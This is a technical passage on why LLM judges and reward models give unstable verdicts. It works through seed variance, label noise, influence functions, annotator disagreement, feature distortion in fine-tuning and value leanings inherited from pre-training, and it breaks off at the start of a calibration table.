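Suppose now that every run fits its labels. A linear judge is the simplest case in which the verdicts can still differ. It describes each pair of answers by d numbers, the differences between the two answers' features, and multiplies them by weights to get a score w·x. A positive score means that answer A wins. Training starts from some initial weights and reduces the squared error, ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², over n labelled pairs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

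w ← w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each training step changes w by a sum of multiples of the training items, whatever the errors in brackets are. If a direction u is at right angles to all of the items, so that u·xᵢ = 0 for every i, then no step can change u·w, and it keeps its starting value however long training lasts. When there are more features (d) than labels (n), there are at least d − n independent directions like this.

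Suppose a judge compares answers A and B on two features, how much more accurate A is and how much more concise it is. The only labelled pair is (1, 0) with label 1, meaning that A was more accurate, equally concise, and preferred. If the weights start at (0.2, 0.03) and the learning rate is 0.5, the weight on accuracy moves to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and on towards 1. The weight on conciseness stays at its starting value of 0.03 because that feature was zero in the only training pair.

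On a new pair (0, 1), where the answers are equally accurate and A is more concise, the score is 0.03 and the judge picks A. With a seed that starts the weight on conciseness at −0.03, the judge picks B. Both judges fit the label perfectly. If a new output layer's starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, two seeds disagree on this pair half the time. On the pair (1, 1), the score is close to 1 with either seed, so both judges pick A.

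A single starting weight of 0.03 has little effect on a score, but a real output layer has thousands of weights, and their effects can add up. Zhang and colleagues give 0.02 as the standard deviation of BERT's initial weights. With 4,096 features and 500 labels, training leaves the weights along at least 3,596 directions at their random starting values. If an item's features had size 1 in each of those directions, these weights would shift its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √3,596, or about 1.2. That is about as large as the average gap between two answers' scores in the T5 experiment. The real shift is probably much smaller, because features are correlated and new items vary mostly in directions that the training items also cover.

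The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property as squared error, because its gradient for a pair is a multiple of the difference between the two answers' features. Adam is a partial exception because it rescales the change to each weight separately, which can move the weights in directions that plain gradient descent would not. The labels still don't determine the right value in those directions.

### Where the randomness enters in LoRA

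LoRA trains two matrices, A and B. B starts at zero, so LoRA initially leaves the model's output unchanged, but A starts with random values that affect what the model learns first. In full fine-tuning, one step on a training item x changes a layer's output for another item x′ in proportion to x·x′, so similar items change together. In LoRA, the first step changes that output in proportion to (Ax)·(Ax′).

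If A has r rows of independent, normally distributed values, this product is right on average but noisy. When x and x′ are the same, the typical relative error is √(2/r), which is 100% at rank 2 and 35% at rank 16. At low ranks, the seed therefore strongly influences how the first labels generalise.

This may partly explain a result in *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which fine-tunes a model of 60 million weights to write database queries. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.3 points with LoRA at rank 2 and 0.8 points with full fine-tuning. But three seeds are very few for comparing spreads. In *AQLoRA*, the variance of one method was 71 times that of another after three seeds each, and only 1.2 times after six.

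### Features that differ between runs

Runs can also diverge when training changes the features themselves. In the linear case, the order of the data doesn't matter once training has converged, but in a deep network it can affect which features the model learns. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 200 million tokens of text, changing only the seed, and averaged their predictions. The average of three models with 300 million weights each did better than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would.

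Averaging helped, so the models must have learned different things. Changing only the data order, or only the initial weights, produced most of the gain. These results come from pre-training, but *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) reports that both factors also matter when models are fine-tuned on a few examples of two-way classification. This is one way the underspecification seen in reward models can arise.

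### More labels than features

When a linear judge has more training labels than features, the training items usually cover every direction in feature space, so squared error has a single best solution. Every seed then leads to the same judge if training converges. The judge can still change if the team collects its labels again, because human labels are noisy.

Suppose each label equals the true score plus independent noise with variance σ². If the rows of the matrix X are the training items, then across repeated sets of labels the judge's score for a new item x has variance

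σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

For large n, XᵀX is close to n times S, the average of xxᵀ over items. The average of xᵀS⁻¹x over items is exactly d, the number of features. The average variance of a score is therefore about

σ² × d / n.

For a linear judge with 48 features, the average variance is about 0.19σ² with 256 labels and 0.014σ² with 3,349, two label budgets that Mukherjee and Sitaram used in their experiments. The first figure is a little low because there are only about five labels per feature. For normally distributed features, it would be 0.23σ².

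### How small differences in score become changed verdicts

The corresponding standard deviations are 0.43σ and 0.12σ. As with reward models, their effect on verdicts depends on the margin. The flip-rate formula from the previous section gives these estimates for two judges fitted to separate sets of labels.

| True margin of the pair | Flip rate with 256 labels | Flip rate with 3,349 labels |
|---|---|---|
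| 0.1σ | 48% | 32% |
| 0.2σ | 44% | 9% |
| 0.5σ | 22% | under 0.01% |
| 1σ | 2% | under 0.01% |

More labels reduce the number of pairs that count as close, but the closest pairs are still unstable even with 3,349 labels. If margins are spread fairly evenly around zero, the overall flip rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Halving the flip rate would take four times as many labels, and thirteen times as many would cut it by a factor of about 3.6.

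### Accuracy across seeds as labels increase

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fully fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model from 2024. They trained it on 30 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, with three seeds. Training could run for up to 500 steps however many labels were used, so runs with few labels were not necessarily very short. The last two columns show the median difference in accuracy between the original seed and each of the other two.

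| Training examples | Median accuracy, original seed | Difference from second seed | Difference from third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 67.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 70.2% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 78.4% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 81.6% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 87.2% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 92.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 93.7% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The gap between seeds hardly changes up to 500 examples, then shrinks to about a third of its initial size. With few examples, the typical gap is two or three points, much smaller than the collapses seen in BERT, though a median would not show an occasional failed run.

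The seed also determined which examples went into the training set, so these figures reflect both the randomness of training and the choice of data. Part of the gap may come from neither, because the accuracies already differed by 2.6 points before any fine-tuning. When labels were fewest, choosing which version of each model to keep added further instability. Je and Raffel kept the version with the lowest loss on a validation set, which had at most ten items when there were 50 training examples.

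These gaps in accuracy only loosely limit the flip rate. Two judges with accuracies of 67.0% and 72.8%, which are among the medians for 50 examples, could have a flip rate anywhere from 5.8% to 60.2%.

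## How far can a few changed labels move the verdicts?

Even if training were perfectly repeatable, a judge would still depend on which labels its developers happened to collect. Suppose people prefer answers with bulleted lists 55% of the time, and a team collects 20 comparisons between an answer with a list and one without. In about 25% of such samples, a majority will favor the answer without a list, and another 16% will end in a tie. With 200 comparisons, a majority will favor the answer without a list in about 7% of samples, and with 2,000, in about three in a million.

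Those figures describe unlucky samples. Collecting more labels makes such samples rarer, but it doesn't raise the share of labels that a systematic change must affect to erase the majority. A typical sample of 20 has 11 votes for lists and 9 against, so changing one vote, or 5% of the labels, produces a tie. A typical sample of 2,000 has 1,100 for and 900 against, so a tie takes 100 changed votes, which is also 5%.

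### The influence of a single label

A judge weighs many features at once, so the effect of one label is harder to see. Influence functions estimate it without retraining. Let n be the number of training items and ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of the loss on item i, which gives the direction in the weights that raises this loss fastest. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. By the approximation in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), deleting item i moves the weights by about

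(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the items cancel out. Deleting an item means the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so the weights shift until they do. The weights shift furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

For a linear Bradley-Terry judge with weights w, let φ(i) be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The judge gives the human's choice a probability of pᵢ = σ(w·φ(i)), and the gradient is −(1 − pᵢ)φ(i). Flipping the label changes the gradient to pᵢφ(i). The difference is exactly φ(i), whatever pᵢ was, so one flipped label moves the margin on a new pair x by about

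(1/n) φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(i)

in size, where φ(x) is the difference between the new pair's features. Deleting the label has the same effect multiplied by 1 − pᵢ. If the judge already gives the label a probability of 95%, deleting it has only a twentieth of the effect of flipping it. Deleting a label that contradicts the judge has nearly the full effect.

To check this against the votes about lists, suppose the judge has a single feature, equal to 1 when the first answer has a list. With 11 of 20 votes for lists, the trained margin is ln(11/9) = 0.20. For this kind of judge, H is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φ(i)φ(i)ᵀ, which here is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Flipping one vote for lists should therefore lower the margin by 1/(20 × 0.2475) = 0.20, to zero, which is the correct margin for a 10–10 tie.

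With more features, the effect of several flips depends heavily on whether they are random. The estimates below are for a linear judge with 48 features, as in the previous section, with 5% of its labels flipped. They assume the judge gives every training pair a probability near 50% and the labels' effects on a new pair follow a normal distribution around zero. A typical flip then moves the margin by 4√48/n.

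| Labels | Labels flipped | Shift from one typical flip | Shift from random flips | Shift from the most influential flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 2.9 |

Random label flips partly cancel, so their total effect grows only with the square root of their number, while the most influential flips all push the same way and their effects add up. With a typical margin of about 1 point, as in the T5 experiment, 25 random flips would change only close verdicts, but the 25 most influential could reverse almost any single verdict. The most influential flips differ from pair to pair, though, and a first-order estimate is rough for changes this large.

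### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and a linear Bradley-Terry judge is a form of logistic regression. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence estimates should match actual retraining in such cases.

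Large networks break the assumptions because fine-tuning often stops short of a minimum and the loss is almost flat along some directions in the weights. H is also too large to compute exactly. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) found that the correlation between estimated and true changes in loss fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found poor results in most of their settings. They point to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the more basic problem that a change in a language model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

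Retraining is an imperfect standard too. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that on very large datasets, even the measured effect of removing one item and retraining can be noisy. This is unsurprising given seed variance, because if a new seed changes 10% of verdicts, comparing two runs can't isolate the effect of one label.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* argues that influence estimates are accurate when read, roughly, as describing how a trained network would respond to a small change in an item's weight if it had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in language models, interprets its influence scores this way and not as direct predictions of retraining.

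Two other papers also give reasons for caution about influence scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under study. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. A high score is therefore a good reason to recheck a label used to fine-tune a judge, but it poorly predicts which verdicts would change without that label.

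### Finding harmful labels in reward models

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this use on labels they had corrupted. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and made the longer answer the preferred one in a fifth of them, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models with LoRA on the original and corrupted labels, then tested them separately on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and pairs where people had preferred the longer one.

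They also estimated how much each label in the corrupted set raised the loss on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. They then flipped the labels with the highest estimates and trained again. The table gives changes in accuracy relative to the model trained on the original labels.

| Training labels | Shorter answer preferred | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −8.6 points | +3.1 points |
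| Corrupted, then 3.28% of labels flipped | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| Corrupted, then 6.56% flipped | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, then 9.84% flipped | +5.6 | −3.8 |

The corrupted labels must have changed at least 5.5% of verdicts across the two sets to change accuracy this much. Overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points because gains on one set partly offset losses on the other. With the original labels, the reward model was right on about 49% of the pairs overall, no better than guessing. Its margins were probably small and easy to change, and a better judge might have been harder to shift. The table gives a single result for each training set, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the random seed.

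Influence scores were fairly good at finding the corrupted labels. A randomly chosen corrupted label scored higher than a randomly chosen intact one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for methods based on the model's confidence or on similarity to the validation pairs. When Min and colleagues instead computed the scores on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, the corrupted label scored higher only 20% of the time. So whether a label counts as harmful depends on which verdicts the team is trying to improve.

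The method also found doubtful labels in the original data. Four people, two of them co-authors, rejudged pairs without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels that scored as most harmful, but with only 13 of 100 random ones. Another paper, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), reports that using influence scores to filter out noisy examples produces stronger reward models. For both results, the scores only have to rank suspect labels near the top, not predict the exact effect of retraining.

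### Two votes in 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how removing votes affects a leaderboard, rather than a trained judge. The leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, using a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model one score. The paper used influence scores to pick votes to remove, then refitted the ranking exactly to check the result. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

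In the two votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gave these results a low probability p, so 1 − p was large and deleting the votes had close to the maximum effect. Random deletions had much less effect. Removing a random 1% of votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials.

More votes did not guarantee a more robust ranking. MT-Bench had only 3,355 human votes, yet changing its leader took 92 of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain this robustness. The gap between the top two scores also matters.

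First place on a leaderboard can depend on one near-tie, while a judge gives verdicts on many pairs, most of which are not so close. The two-vote result is therefore weak evidence of how many of a judge's verdicts could change. The exact check also takes much less compute for a leaderboard, where refitting means estimating one number per model, than for a judge, where it would mean another fine-tuning run.

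### Near-certain preferences

Labels on one-sided comparisons can have surprisingly large effects on other pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two scores. Log-odds therefore add along a chain of answers i, k and j:

log-odds(i beats j) = log-odds(i beats k) + log-odds(k beats j).

Suppose k beats j 2% of the time, which gives log-odds of −3.89, and i beats k 99% of the time, which gives log-odds of 4.60. The sum is 0.70, so i beats j with probability 0.67. If i beats k 98% of the time instead, the sum is zero and the probability falls to 0.50. In 100 comparisons between i and k, changing one label is enough to cause that drop, because k then has two wins instead of one. A third win for k would lower the probability to 0.40 and reverse the verdict on i and j, without any change to the labels on that pair.

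Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit. A small change in the probability that i beats k changes the probability that i beats j at a relative rate of

p(i beats j) × (1 − p(i beats j)) / [p(i beats k) × (1 − p(i beats k))],

which is about 22 at the starting point of the example. The rate grows without bound as p(i beats k) approaches 1 while i and j stay closely matched. Similar sensitivity arises in any model whose probabilities depend smoothly on score differences, as long as it meets a few basic conditions.

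Xu and Kankanhalli also consider two models trained on the same preferences. One learns a probability of 0.9999 that i beats k, and the other learns 0.9801, a difference that randomness in training could be enough to cause. With p(k beats j) still at 0.02, the first model gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j and the second about 50%. Training loss barely distinguishes the two models, because if i wins a labelled comparison with k, the loss is 0.0001 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

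A training pair also contributes to the Hessian H in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.0099 when the model is 99% sure of the winner, so near-certain pairs do little to constrain the weights. These results come from the model's formula, not from measurements of trained judges. Labels comparing i and j directly would constrain the verdict between them, so the risk of instability is greatest when one-sided comparisons are the only link between two answers.

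### Changing the mix of data

In practice, teams tend to change whole batches of labels, for instance by adding examples from a new task. Hu and colleagues studied this with Themis, their judge trained on gradings by GPT-4. They trained ten judges, each on 800 records from one kind of task. All ten did better overall than the model without fine-tuning, but some got worse at particular tasks. Training on closed questions, which have a definite answer, made the judge worse at grading open questions and translations. Training on translation or programming made the judge worse at grading that same task.

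Next, they kept the total at 800 records and varied the mix of tasks. Cutting the combined share of open questions, creative writing and reading comprehension from two-thirds to a half, which means replacing about 133 records, reduced the judge's combined score from 0.4 to 0.2. The best mix scored 0.3959, nearly as high as the 0.4005 for the full set of 14,010 records. Adding random records in the same proportions did not reliably improve the score, but selecting records by difficulty raised it to 0.4095 with 3,200 records.

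The 6% figure probably makes the best mix look slightly better than it is. Hu and colleagues needed many trials to find a good mix, so the best one may have scored well partly by luck on the test items. They also report no repeated runs, and they describe the effect of the proportions as unpredictable. When a score halves after a change to one record in six, some of the drop could come from the random seed or the particular records drawn. The experiment gives stronger evidence that small training sets can produce very different judges than it does for any particular mix being best.

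The balance of scores in the training data also matters. About 56% of the grades in the data for an earlier version of Themis were 4 out of 5, and the judge gave far too many 4s. Removing some of the training examples graded 4 cut its average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points.

### Pairs that help and pairs that hurt

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) sorts preference pairs by how a reward model's loss on them behaved during training. Most pairs were what the paper calls robust, with a low average loss. On non-robust pairs, the loss was high and the model usually contradicted the label. On ambiguous pairs, the loss fluctuated and predictions were close to chance. The researchers read through the ambiguous pairs and found a number whose two responses people would struggle to tell apart.

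They then trained a reward model on each group, using half as many pairs as the full dataset, and trained a chatbot with each reward model. GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
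| Full dataset | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

On both tasks, training on half the data produced a better chatbot than training on all of it. But sorting pairs this way is circular, as the paper acknowledges, because the reward model was trained on the same noisy labels it helps to sort. A robust pair is one where the label and the model agree, so selecting these pairs may also preserve the model's mistakes. Some of the non-robust labels could accurately record an unusual preference.

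The same paper tested random errors by flipping 20% or 40% of training labels. For reward models trained on Anthropic's data, accuracy on pairs from the same source fell from 68.1% to 66.5% and then 60.0%. For those trained on Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then 60.6%. Accuracy may have fallen less with Anthropic's data because its labels were already noisy. The paper cites an estimate that 20% to 30% of its preferences are.

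Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. A flip rate of 20% would reduce the 55% majority for lists to 53%, and a rate of 40% would reduce it to 51%. The team would then need about 2.8 times as many labels to detect the majority at the 20% rate and 25 times as many at 40%, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the majority's lead. But if the errors all favour longer answers, more labels of the same kind only reinforce that bias.

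### A different annotator is a different dataset

Much of this noise is disagreement between people. When each item gets only one label, that label depends on who happened to see it. If Anthropic's researchers relabeled the crowd workers' pairs and disagreed at the 37% rate mentioned earlier, they would reverse more than five times the share of labels that Min and colleagues reversed.

Majority voting reduces the problem mainly where people already agree. The next table gives the chance that two independent samples of annotators produce opposite labels for the same pair.

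| Share of people who prefer answer A | One annotator each | Majority of five each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 43% |
| 75% | 38% | 19% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a substantial fraction of comparisons receive split votes in recent datasets with several annotators. A majority label does not record the split.

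How much a change of annotators moves the judge depends on why the annotators disagree. If their differences are unrelated from one item to the next, the effect resembles flipping labels at random. If one annotator consistently values brevity and another values detail, the changed labels all push the judge in the same direction. Such consistent differences can arise without anyone making a mistake. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert and a non-expert gave every answer the same marks for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted those marks differently, with the expert penalising verbosity and the non-expert rewarding it. They agreed on only 73% of preferences. The researchers chose the weights to produce 70% to 80% agreement, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

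Careful reading therefore can't settle every disagreement. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judges, argues that judge training should specify which attributes take priority and how to resolve trade-offs between them, as well as which answers people preferred. Without such rules, the judge learns the priorities of whoever supplied the labels.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that common training methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method, designed for training chatbots directly on preferences, estimates how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between inferring the likely true preference for each pair and updating the probability that each annotator reports it correctly. This requires several people to label the same pairs, so it can't be used on a dataset with one label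 per item. It also assumes that a true preference exists, so it may rate someone with consistent but unusual priorities as unreliable.

Soft labels avoid that assumption by recording the share of annotators who chose each answer, and they also limit the influence of any one person. With five annotators and a majority label, changing one vote in a 3–2 split flips the label and changes the gradient by φ(i). With a soft label, the same vote changes it by φ(i)/5. Fitting the full distribution of human ratings extends this approach. Soft labels still lose information in a Bradley-Terry judge. Fang and colleagues point out that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A pair that sharply divides people can then get the same near-zero margin as a pair that everyone considers equally good.

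## How does fine-tuning alter what the model learned in pre-training?

Fine-tuning can change a model's pre-training prior, which consists of its internal features, its leanings and its ability to follow a written rubric. Much of the ability to follow a rubric comes from instruction training after pre-training.

Fine-tuning starts from internal features that are worth keeping, because they can identify the better answer much more accurately than the model's verdicts do. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open models on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better. The models' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. Small classifiers trained on the same models' internal activations averaged 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface properties.

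### Features that no longer match the output layer

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that full fine-tuning can spoil good features when the output layer starts from random values, as it does in a reward model. They analyse a model with two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x into features Bx, and the second, v, turns the features into a score v·Bx. With squared error and learning rate η, one training step changes the first layer by

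B ← B − η Σ (v·Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ.

As with the linear judge, training changes nothing in directions at right angles to every training input. But it changes the features for inputs like the training data, and the output layer adapts to the new features. Other inputs still produce the old features, which no longer match the output layer.

Suppose pre-training gave a judge one feature, overall quality, equal to *a* times the difference in accuracy plus *c* times the difference in conciseness. Both *a* and *c* are 1, and people value accuracy and conciseness equally. The output layer is a single weight *v* that starts at 0, and the labelled pairs differ only in accuracy. If we train *v* alone, it rises to 1 and the judge scores every pair correctly, including those that differ in conciseness.

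If we train the feature as well, a and v rise together. With very small steps, a² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when av = 1, at a = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The judge now weights accuracy correctly but gives conciseness a weight of only vc = 0.79. If answer A is more accurate by 1 and answer B is more concise by 1.1, people would choose B, but the judge scores A higher by 0.14.

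The weight that full fine-tuning puts on conciseness depends on where v starts. If v starts at 2 instead of 0, the weight ends at 1.82. Two seeds can therefore fit the same labels perfectly and still weight conciseness very differently, so distortion of the features can add to the variance between runs. Training the output layer alone brings v to 1 from either start, and if v starts at 1, full fine-tuning changes nothing.

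This is why Kumar and colleagues suggest fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. They tested this on image classification, training on six datasets and testing on ten others that differed from them. In one case, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| What was trained | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
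|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The output layer alone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The output layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Overfitting late in training does not explain the gap. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer. The toy judge behaves the same way, since its weight on conciseness rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1.

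The measured feature changes match the theory less closely. In the linear model, some features don't move at all, but on a dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images almost as far as those of familiar ones (an average distance of 0.0167, compared with 0.0188). Inputs to a real network share most of the weights, so the mismatch between familiar and unfamiliar images is probably milder than the theory suggests. Fitting the output layer first cut both distances to about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

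It is uncertain how far this carries over to judges. The tasks all involved images, and the training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million examples. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely copied the training data, and it can do better when the original features are poor. The argument also fits reward models better than judges that write their verdicts, because those judges don't need a new output layer.

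### Leanings that survive training

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's scores depend heavily on the language model it started from, even though it should score answers as its annotators would. The researchers ask a question with a one-word answer and have the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the reply. This reveals preferences that nobody thought to test for. In earlier work, some of the same researchers asked for the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

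To measure the difference, the 2026 study used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing, which shows that the models weren't just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The difference is one of degree, though, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. Gemma averaged five communion words and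 no agency words, and Llama averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

These ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers. Again, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. This held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pre-trained.

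They also treated the gap between the two language models as a reward model in its own right. If developers train a model π₁ to maximise a reward r while staying close to where it started, the best possible result is a model π₂ that gives answer y a probability proportional to π₁(y|x) × e^(βr(x, y)), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on x.

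Any two models therefore define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw log-ratio is a poor guide in practice because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, its log-ratio is 9.2 but its weighted score is only 0.00000005. A word that goes from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.44. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly widened with model size.

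### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using LoRA with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first 4,000 steps (64,000 comparisons), then stayed about the same for the rest of training. A second pass over the data did not close it.

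Training on more preference comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, while changing the source of the preferences made little difference. The researchers used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and the gap largely disappeared at roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and a gap between Qwen and Llama remained even with the most data. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had added a penalty to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

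Even 13,000 comparisons is almost nine times the largest label budget in *Human-Residual Steering*. A judge trained on a few hundred general preferences would probably keep nearly all of its starting model's leaning on this question. But a small amount of data can change a leaning if the data addresses it directly. To check their weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 360 short examples whose answers were words such as "obedience" and "tradition". After 50 passes, the model answered new versions of the question with one of those words every time. The amounts of data aren't directly comparable, because Gemma was trained on target answers rather than comparisons. Still, the result suggests that inherited leanings aren't especially hard to change, and that they persist because ordinary preference data rarely bears on them.

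One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study does not report how often inherited leanings reverse verdicts on ordinary pairs of long answers. The controlled runs also used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would vary with the seed. But seed variance is unlikely to explain the main result, because the same pattern appeared in other developers' reward models and in the language models before reward training.

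### Persistence and distortion in one model

The inherited bias is a case of persistence. The developers wanted training to replace it with the annotators' preferences, but this only partly worked. Distortion is the opposite problem, in which training changes something that was already right and that the labels gave no reason to change.

A single fine-tuning run can leave one part of what the model learned in pre-training unchanged and alter another, as it does in the toy judge. The quality feature's weight on conciseness, c, keeps its pre-training value because no labelled pair tests it, so if c had been wrong from the start, it would have stayed wrong. The weight on accuracy rises from 1 to 1.27, which upsets the correct balance between the two. More pairs about accuracy would neither test c nor restore that balance.

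Persistent leanings are also hard to find by retraining with new seeds, because every run starts with the same leaning. Comparing judges built on different base models is more informative. Consistent with this, reward models in the T5 experiment disagreed more when they came from different pre-training runs than when they shared one.

### Training on the verdict can inflate confidence

A judge that writes its verdict assigns a probability to each possible verdict token, such as "A" or "B". A team can use these probabilities to decide which items to send to a person, provided the probabilities are calibrated. For example, verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

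The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the judge gives the labelled verdict. Suppose 70% of people prefer A on a certain kind of pair, and the judge can't tell such pairs apart. The loss is then lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.7, which is calibrated. But with a few hundred labels and billions of weights, a model can memorize the label for each training pair. The loss is then lowest when every label gets a probability of 1, even where people would disagree, and this confidence can carry over to new pairs. Consistent with this, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which tested Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, describes the smallest of its six commonsense datasets as the most prone to overconfidence after fine-tuning.

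Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on two open Qwen models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights. The models chose from numbered options, and the researchers recorded the probability of each number. The tasks were general decisions with definite answers, not judgements of quality, but the training resembled that of a judge that outputs only a verdict. One training set, the intent set, was half customer-style requests to sort by purpose and half commonsense questions. Another mixed such requests with reasoning problems.

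The table reports expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. The accuracy figures and the first error column come from 231 test questions that differed from the training data, and the second error column comes from a much larger set of standard benchmarks. The last column shows the number of "yes" answers to 74 yes/no questions, 35 of which had "yes" as the correct answer.

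| Model and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, standard benchmarks | "Yes" answers |
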